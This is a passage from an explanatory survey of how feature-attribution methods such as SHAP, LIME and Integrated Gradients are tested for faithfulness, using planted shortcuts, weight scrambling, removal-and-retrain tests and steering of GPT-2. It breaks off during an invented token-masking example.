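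They also trained additive models on real data, some that add up smooth curves and others that add up the outputs of small neural networks. The table shows the average cosine distance between the scores and the model's actual terms, which is 0 if the scores are proportional to the terms and 1 if they are unrelated.

| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR (conditional) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
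| House prices | Networks | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| Reoffending | Curves | 0.000 | – | 0.781 |
| Reoffending | Networks | 0.001 | – | 0.062 |
| Consumer credit | Curves | 0.003 | – | 0.949 |
| Consumer credit | Networks | 0.001 | – | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 |

SHAP's errors on the tables are almost zero, as expected from Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem that interventional SHAP recovers additive models exactly. This is good evidence that the software behaves as the theorem predicts. SHAPR, a package that takes correlations into account, has larger errors. Its conditional scores were likely to do worse in this comparison because they give credit to correlated features that a term doesn't use, though the result surprised Carmichael and Scheirer.

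Most neural networks have more interactions than these models. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that if a method does poorly on additive models, it shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary networks. Their argument applies strongly to LIME, but SHAP's results in the table are too good to support it.

### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues built convolutional networks, setting every weight by hand, to test attributions on something closer to an image classifier. One has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and predicts which of those colours has the most pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. Pixels of a given colour raise the predicted probability of that colour, while pixels from patches of other colours lower it.

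Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the attributed credit went to relevant pixels and what share of the relevant pixels got credit. They combined the two measures into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, but failed on both kinds when they checked them separately. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

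Exact Shapley values would not do this if each pixel were one feature and the plain background were the baseline. By the symmetry axiom, pixels of the same colour would get the same score. The fault therefore lies with DeepSHAP or its settings, not with the Shapley formula. Users can't avoid it by switching to exact scores, though, because no computer could evaluate every set of pixels. (SHAP scores for features inside a language model show a similar pattern in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), tracking the size of a feature's effect moderately well but not its direction.)

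Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, a very dark grey. It failed when the baseline was black, the default in many applications, even though the two colours look nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues knew the right baseline only because they had designed the images. LIME passed or failed depending on which program they used to divide the image into patches.

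Zhang and colleagues also used their hand-built network to check a common faithfulness test. The *insertion* test adds pixels back to an image in order of their scores and records how quickly the model's output recovers. But trained networks can behave unpredictably on partly restored images. When the researchers gave their network similarly erratic responses to unfamiliar colours, the correlation between the insertion test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02. For the deletion test, which removes pixels instead, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.47. A poor result on these tests can therefore mean that the network responded erratically to the altered images, even if the attribution was accurate.

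### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Setting weights by hand removes any doubt about what a network uses, but developers don't build networks that way. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained networks in the normal way but on altered data. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and reassigned the labels at random, so the bird carried no information about the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, so a network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

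Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks classified more than 95% of test images correctly. For those networks, they calculated what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the region where the alteration could appear. They included unaltered images because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label.

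The share of attribution scores inside the region should have been close to 100%. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%. Scores placed at random would average 40% inside the region, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect.

SHAP worked best on watermarks. As a network learned to detect the watermark, SHAP gave it a larger share of the credit. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the labels keep some connection with the bird species, and SHAP gave the watermark less credit as that connection grew stronger, as it should. They saw no consistent pattern like this for the other alterations. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, but people need the most help finding artefacts they can't easily see.

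The missing 31% could be defended on the grounds that high accuracy on the test images only limits how a network treats ordinary photographs, while SHAP also runs the network on images with parts masked out. The network may respond to the bird or the sky in those images, and a score for the sky would then be faithful to the function. Impossible records in a table raise the same problem. This defence doesn't help a developer who wants to find the watermark, because the developer cares about the photographs that the network will actually see.

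Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to predict the labels from these articles with over 97% accuracy. Some researchers read a network's *attention weights*, which determine how much each word counts in its summary of the text, as attributions. Only 8.6% of the total weight fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the text, so attention barely did better than chance.

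### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Zhou and colleagues knew where the watermark was, but a developer checking a real model usually doesn't know which shortcut it has learned, if any. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

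They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the mark to images from other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class, they counted the network as relying on the mark. For the normal networks used as a comparison, fewer than 10% switched. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient), but not SHAP. To compare attribution maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

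On hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the maps for shortcut networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These methods can therefore help confirm a suspected visible shortcut if the user looks at images that contain it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, Adebayo and colleagues report similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21.

Normal networks did not use the tag, but when an X-ray had one, their maps also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, and an engineer who trusted the map could easily reject a sound model.

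To represent a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut and normal networks on X-rays without a tag. If the maps look alike, the user can't detect the shortcut from them. Guided Backprop's maps had a similarity of 0.75, but for the other three methods it was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Those differences still wouldn't help much in practice, because a user usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with. Even with both, the user couldn't tell from the differences that a hospital tag was the cause.

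They also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
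|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. Only people who had both TCAV and the warning clearly rejected the shortcut network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when people don't know about the shortcut. SmoothGrad did lower the rating from 4 to 3 compared with no explanation, but a rating of 3 wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from deploying the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges their conclusion. It uses a different measure of whether explanations reveal shortcuts, and argues that some may reveal unknown ones.

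### Planted-feature tests in 2026

More recent work gives further reason to doubt that a highlighted watermark reveals a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, which made it a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the last it never appeared. Networks trained under the first condition scored 0.92 on images with the same 80/20 pattern, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that they had come to rely on it.

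Attributions should give the watermark much more credit in those networks than in the others. Clark and colleagues tested Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP with gradients, and four other methods. In all three conditions, the watermarked area got about twice as much credit per pixel as the image as a whole. When the picture had no watermark, the same area got about average credit.

For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark explained 63% of the variation in the share of credit given to the watermark area. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common but uninformative explained only 2%. Across all five methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, and its usefulness in training explained 2% to 3%.

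Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how prominent something is in the image. They repeated the experiment with the colours stored in reverse, so dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less credit when the watermark was present. The baseline is probably part of the reason. Like Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP multiplies gradients by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so if the baseline is zero, pixels with high values tend to get larger scores.

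Credit for an uninformative watermark isn't always an error. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training did slightly worse when watermarks appeared on half of the test images (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermarks did affect their outputs. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may have to process them to discount them. But the 2% is harder to excuse, because the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the 80/20 networks used the watermark to make their decisions. The networks trained on equally common watermarks had no such drop.

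In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) change one part of a trained model's input and use the resulting change in output as the right answer, rather than assuming that the model learned what they planted. For one model with three numeric features, each between 0 and 1, the right answer is the change in output when a feature falls by 0.01. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to this answer, plain gradients scored 0.98 and KernelSHAP scored 0.60.

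KernelSHAP used only 25 samples, but three features have just eight possible subsets, so sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is that KernelSHAP measured the effect of replacing a feature with zero, while the right answer in this test was the effect of a small change, which is almost what a gradient measures. The result is useful to someone interested in small changes, but it doesn't show that KernelSHAP mismeasured the effects it was meant to measure.

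They also tested series of up to 1,251 numbers that traced the outlines of bird shapes. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 when it treated every number as a separate feature. Two versions of SHAP designed for time series, which rate whole stretches at a time, scored 0.39 and 0.42. Grouping related features raised the scores a lot, but neither version came close to the right answer.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

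*Explainability in machine learning*, by Cickovic and Serafino, reported a simulation in June 2026. It appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated two tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one table and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and stronger correlations between a few of them. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

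The study fitted four models to each table: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. It applied four methods to each model: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature varies) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled). It then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking given by the weights used to generate the target, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

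With independent features, the agreement between the rankings was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement over the top ten features typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight often rose to the top. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and can hide what really drives a model's behaviour.

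The simulation doesn't establish the part about the model's behaviour, because it compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, which may differ from what each fitted model uses. As with the duplicate income columns, a model could use only a copy of the feature that generated the target. Interventional SHAP would correctly attribute the predictions to the copy, but its ranking would be the reverse of the one from the generating weights. The effect is weaker with correlations below 1, but a random forest can still split on a substitute for the original feature. Low agreement could therefore come from the model, the explanation or both.

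The linear regression offers a way to separate these errors. By the linear formula, if the features have similar spreads, ranking them by average absolute interventional score is the same as ranking them by the size of their fitted coefficients, however correlated they are. And with 50,000 rows, the fitted coefficients should be very close to the true ones. Even if the other features explain 90% of a feature's variation, and the feature and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is

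$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{50{,}000 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.014.$$

For this model, interventional SHAP should therefore reproduce the true ranking almost perfectly, except for near-ties. If it doesn't, the cause must be something more specific than mild correlation, such as features with very different spreads, extremely strong correlations between some features, or a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations.

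Carmichael and Scheirer's results support the same conclusion. They compared SHAP with the terms of models fitted to real tables, whose columns are unlikely to be independent, and found almost no error. They also object to earlier tests that compared SHAP scores directly with regression coefficients, because the scores also depend on the feature's value and the background data. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenXAI, a widely used benchmark that treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the right explanation for every data point.

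The simulation is still good evidence that analysts have a fair chance of being wrong when they fit one model to correlated data, run SHAP and read the top features as the real causes of default. Analysts often do this, so the warning matters whether the error comes from the model or the explanation. Cickovic and Serafino recommend scoring related features in groups and testing how the output responds to "what if" changes in the inputs.

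### A feature that says nothing about the target

A perfect model can need a feature that is unrelated to the target. Suppose the target $z$ is the weight of the jam in a jar. Feature $a$ is the weight of the full jar, and $b$ is the weight of the same jar when empty. If the glass weighs $n$, then $a = z + n$ and $b = n$, so the best model is $a - b$. If the weight of the glass is unrelated to the amount of jam, $b$ alone doesn't help predict $z$.

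Statisticians call $b$ a *suppressor* because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two equations to show the problem with treating a model's weights as measures of importance. The weights are 1 and −1, which suggests the two features contribute equally.

If every quantity is measured as a difference from its average, a jar with 1 unit more jam and 2 units more glass than average has $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and the model outputs 1. Interventional SHAP scores $a$ at 3 and $b$ at −2. The score for $b$ is faithful to the model, because setting $b$ to its average of 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3.

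Using $b$ improves the model's predictions. If $z$ and $n$ are normally distributed with equal variance, the best prediction from $a$ alone is $a/2$, which leaves half of the variance in $z$ unexplained. With both $a$ and $b$, the model can predict $z$ exactly.

Conditional SHAP doesn't give $b$ a score of zero either. Knowing only $b$ leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing only $a$ raises it to 1.5. The scores are

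$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1.5) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1.25, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1-1.5) = -0.25.$$

Some researchers count any credit for $b$ as a mistake. Clark and colleagues cite Wilming and colleagues (2022), who require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. They trace the problem with suppressors back to Haufe and colleagues (2014), among others. A scientist looking for signs of a disease has good reason to require this association, since a suppressor would be a false lead.

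But this requirement concerns the data, so an attribution that is faithful to the model can violate it. An engineer needs to know that the model uses $b$, because the predictions will go wrong if the scale for empty jars breaks. The engineer could not learn this from the lack of association between $b$ and $z$. Even a comparison with the data has more than one possible right answer, because $b$ has a weight of −1 in the equation $z = a - b$ but a correlation of 0 with $z$. Someone who tests an attribution has to decide whether it should match the weight, the correlation, or what the model does.

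### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

If a method fails on a model built to rely on known features, that is strong evidence against trusting the method in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that one failure is enough to show that a method isn't faithful for every model of a given kind, while a pass shows only that it worked on the model tested. How often the method will fail on ordinary models depends on how similar they are to the test models. Models with hand-set weights may behave in ways that trained models never would, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones.

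Planted features are also unusually simple. In the bird experiment, one alteration carried all the information about the label, and the researchers knew which pixels it affected. Features that models learn on their own may be faint, spread over the whole input and mixed with legitimate evidence. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave traces all over an image, so an attribution might have no particular area to highlight.

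In these tests, attributions generally did worse when the planted feature was harder to see. SHAP assigned less importance to small watermarks than to large ones, and the gradient methods mostly missed the blurred background. This suggests that attributions are less reliable at revealing subtle shortcuts than results on visible tags and watermarks imply. However, there were only a few image experiments, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP.

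Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The developer plants a known feature in the data, trains a model that has to use it, and checks that the chosen attribution method finds it. This also tests the baseline and other settings the developer intends to use. The planted features should include faint and widespread ones, because a dry run with only a large watermark would test SHAP where it already works best.

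## Tests on trained neural networks and language models

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test what should happen if a method's scores are faithful. Scrambling the network's weights should change the scores, removing high-scoring inputs should damage the predictions, and altering a high-scoring quantity inside the network should change the network's output. Each check relies on an assumption that can fail, and a method can do well on one check and badly on another.

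### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of the network should depend on them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps do. They computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights nearest the network's output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They kept replacing weights, moving towards the input, until no learned weights remained, and compared each new map with the original.

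An attribution map can't help anyone debug a network if it hardly changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Guided Backprop failed this test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of the image.

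Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar to the original when the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions, but when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of an image's pixels have the value 1, the rest are 0, and the baseline is all zeros. Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP then give each pixel a score equal to its weight times its value, so 80% of the pixels score zero whatever the weights are. For two unrelated sets of weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected correlation between the signed maps is 0. Between the unsigned maps it is about

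$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\frac{2}{\pi}}{p-p^2\,\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.58, \qquad p = 0.2.$$

Each map is exactly accurate for its own model. The maps look alike because they come from the same image, so a visible digit in an attribution map is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested DeepLift SHAP, a version of DeepSHAP, and found that its maps changed when the weights were random.

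Yona and Greenfeld object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of images can decide the result. Each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A network with random weights may still respond to the digit's shape, so a correct map would highlight the digit both before and after the weights are scrambled.

They therefore designed tasks where the correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop's maps for the trained networks now looked clearly different from its maps for random ones, and in the two-photograph task the trained network's maps highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

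Guided Backprop can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence is mainly example maps that look different, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass the test once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can pass these checks. A method that outputs random noise produces an unrelated map every time, so its maps change as much as the test could require. The usual index of visual similarity gives pairs of such maps a score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients of deep networks also look rather like noise, which may be partly why they do well.

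Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after scrambling. Scrambling starts at the output, so the layers nearest the image still work as before. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful method must give it a low score whatever the later weights are. Many networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

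This second argument explains some similarity after part of the network is scrambled, but Guided Backprop's maps also stayed similar after every learned weight was scrambled. The objection about the choice of images is the better defence against that result.

The test is therefore most useful for ruling out a method on a particular task, but researchers also use it as evidence in a method's favor. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new image classifier and takes the low similarity of its maps after scrambling as a sign that they show what the model uses, although the noise generator would have passed the same check.

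### Removing inputs without retraining

The deletion test uses only the order of the scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a related measure that also uses their sizes. It has since become known as the *faithfulness correlation*. One draws many random sets $S$ of a fixed size, replaces the features in each set with baseline values, and records how far the output falls. The measure is the correlation between those falls and the total scores of the features removed:

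$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\;\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\,,\;\; f(x)-f\bigl(x \text{ with } S \text{ at baseline}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

For a linear model and a single baseline, SHAP gets a perfect 1, because each removal lowers the output by exactly the sum of the removed scores. When features interact, the result depends on how many are removed at once. For example, for the model $2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3$ at the input (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, SHAP splits the product equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the exact scores are 1, 1 and 1.5.

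If we remove one feature at a time, the output falls by 2, 2 and 1.5. The feature with the highest score causes the smallest fall, so the correlation between scores and falls is −1. If we remove two at a time, the output falls by 2 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and by 3.5 for either of the other pairs. The pairs' summed scores are 2, 2.5 and 2.5, so the correlation is +1. The same exact scores therefore get the worst possible result when we remove one feature at a time and the best possible result when we remove two.

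Bhatt and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks trained on three tabular datasets. In each cell below, the first number was computed with a baseline of zeros and the second with the average of the training data as the baseline.

| Method | Incomes, 2 removed | Irises, 2 removed | Intensive care, 10 removed | Intensive care, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
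| Plain gradient | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.45 |

SHAP ranked first on the income and iris datasets, and Bhatt and colleagues conclude that it is the most faithful method for smaller datasets. On the intensive-care data, it did worse than Integrated Gradients in every column of the table. The ranking of the other methods depended on the settings. With 20 values removed, plain gradients had the lowest result in the table under one baseline and the highest under the other.

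SHAP also has a built-in advantage when it uses the same baseline as the test, because the test then runs the model on the same kind of partly filled-in inputs that SHAP used to compute its scores. A high correlation shows that a list of separate scores summarises the model's outputs on those inputs well, but not that those inputs are suitable for studying the model.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in the remaining pixels.

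The original network failed because speckled images with nine-tenths of their pixels in one flat colour are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike any of its training images. The deletion test would count this failure as damage from removing important pixels, even though the ranking was random.

### Removing inputs and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. They used an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image. They then replaced the top-scoring share of pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with those pixels replaced, a fall in accuracy should mean that the pixels held useful information.

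In a test with five networks trained for each setting on three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each map, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

They did not test SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same procedure with DeepSHAP on small photographs. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop gave the same result.

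The obvious objection to the retraining test is that the new network is a different model. Suppose someone weighs the empty jar from the suppressor example on two slightly inaccurate scales, which give readings $b$ and $c$. The full jar weighs $a = z + n$, where $z$ is the jam and $n$ the glass, and the best model is close to $a - \tfrac12 b - \tfrac12 c$. If we measure weights as differences from their averages and replace $b$ with its average of 0, this model outputs about $z + \tfrac12 n$ instead of $z$. A model trained without $b$ learns $a - c$ and is almost as accurate as the original. So $b$ is unimportant by the retraining test, although the original model used it for every jar.

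The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has a similar structure. All 16 features contain a shared source of noise, and four also contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues considered the worst possible ranking to be one that puts the 12 features without signal first. Removing those features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

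They present the early damage as an error in the test without retraining, but it correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features. A least-squares model uses those features to subtract the noise from the other four. The retraining test correctly showed a fact about the data, which is that a new model could do without the 12 features.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and that accuracy may stay high because the inputs are redundant. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of key features in the dataset, which seems the safer interpretation. Someone choosing which sensors to keep may want that information, but it doesn't show whether an attribution is faithful to one trained network.

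Even as a measure of information in the data, ROAR depends on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph at random. New networks still reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed, but only 28% with a single rectangle removed. Neither method used any information about the model, but a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours much more easily than it can infer a missing head.

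Blurring an attribution map turns scattered high scores into patches. It cannot add information about the model, because the filter's only input is the map. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. With ROAD, a variant that fills in the removed pixels differently, the first kind improved the result in 78 comparisons and the second in 76.

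Popular methods tend to produce grainy maps, which weakens the finding that they are no better than random. Some of their poor results may come from the scatter of high-scoring pixels rather than a failure to find the right region. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought its result level with Grad-CAM's, which supports this explanation.

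According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), Rong and colleagues found that ROAR ranks methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

### Opposite results for the same method

Binder and colleagues began their work because two kinds of test had given opposite results for Guided Backprop. It did badly when they scrambled the network's weights. But it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they replaced high-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and did not retrain the network. Tests that retrain the network give a result different from both of these.

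| Method | Scrambled weights | Blurred patches, no retraining | Removal with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes only if signs count | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Guided Backprop | Fails on standard tasks, passes on custom ones | Better than the two above | No better than random |

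These results are compatible because a map can mark regions that matter to a network without depending much on the network. In a photograph of one centred object, for example, an edge detector marks the object, and blurring the object usually makes the prediction worse. A high score on the blurring test is therefore more convincing if an edge detector scores clearly lower on the same images. Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector as a control in their retraining test.

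The test without retraining is better evidence of what one particular network responds to, provided the altered images still look fairly natural. Blurred patches look more natural than patches of flat colour. Scrambling the network's weights is a useful extra check that the map doesn't just reproduce the image.

### Intervening inside a language model

Replacing pixels or words often makes the input unnatural. Researchers can instead leave the input alone and change a quantity inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

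The quantities came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as praise. The dictionary in this study had 32,768 directions. The researchers call each one a feature, although it is a quantity inside the model, not an input variable.

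The researchers ran film reviews through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each direction was active at the last token. They then trained *probes*, small separate classifiers, to predict from these activations whether a review was positive. One probe was linear and another was a small neural network. They used SHAP to score each direction's contribution to a probe's output and averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences.

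They measured actual effects by *steering* GPT-2, which means adding to one direction's activation and letting the model continue its computation. The effect was the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 directions that were active often enough and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

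| Score | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |

SHAP thus only weakly indicated how much a direction mattered, and did not indicate whether it made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. The linear probe's own weights, which require no attribution method, were much better at predicting the sign of this effect.

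The researchers conclude that size and direction need separate tests. But the design has an important mismatch, because SHAP explained the probe while the effects came from GPT-2. A probe can learn to read information that GPT-2 stores but doesn't use to choose its next word. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, so their low correlation with GPT-2's behaviour can't come from errors in explaining the probe. The researchers chose this comparison because people who study such directions want to know about the language model.

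The way they averaged the scores creates a further problem. By the linear formula, averaging a direction's scores over the 2,000 sentences gives its weight times a difference in average activation:

$$\text{weight} \times (\text{average over the 2,000 sentences} - \text{average over the 100 background sentences}).$$

Both groups are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is only sampling error. By chance, it is positive for some directions and negative for others, and with large enough samples every average would approach zero. The linear probe should therefore give a near-zero correlation with direction, even if SHAP is perfectly right about each sentence. The weights keep their signs, so they don't have this problem. For the neural-network probe, positive and negative scores should also largely cancel, though less exactly.

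In a fairer test, the researchers switched directions off in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. Among directions that were active in the sentence, the scores' average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural-network probe. The correlations with the size of the effect were 0.202 and 0.077. Averaging was part of the problem, but agreement was still weak without it.

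The researchers also edited sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, SHAP scored a changed direction above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, close to chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many directions. Another likely reason is that most directions are inactive most of the time. If the deleted word had been activating a direction, removing the word returns that direction's activation to near the background average, so SHAP gives it a score near zero.

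The measure of GPT-2's behaviour was imperfect, moving in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. The results also depended on which directions were used. When the researchers drew random groups of 20 directions instead of using all 116, no result remained significant after correction across ten draws. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, so it is better evidence that such scores need checking than of how faithful they usually are.

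### Attributing an answer to words

Most users of language models want to know which parts of their text led to an answer. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. A *token-level attribution* scores each input token for its contribution to the probability of one output token. Explaining an answer of 50 tokens therefore produces 50 lists of scores, which users must read separately or combine.

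SHAP treats the tokens as the players, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the output token when the model receives only the tokens in $S$. The analyst masks the rest, for example by replacing them with a placeholder, which removes much of what makes a sentence meaningful. Suppose a model classifies "The film was not good" as positive or negative, and masking "not", "good" or both gives the following probabilities (the numbers are invented).

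| Visible words | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 |

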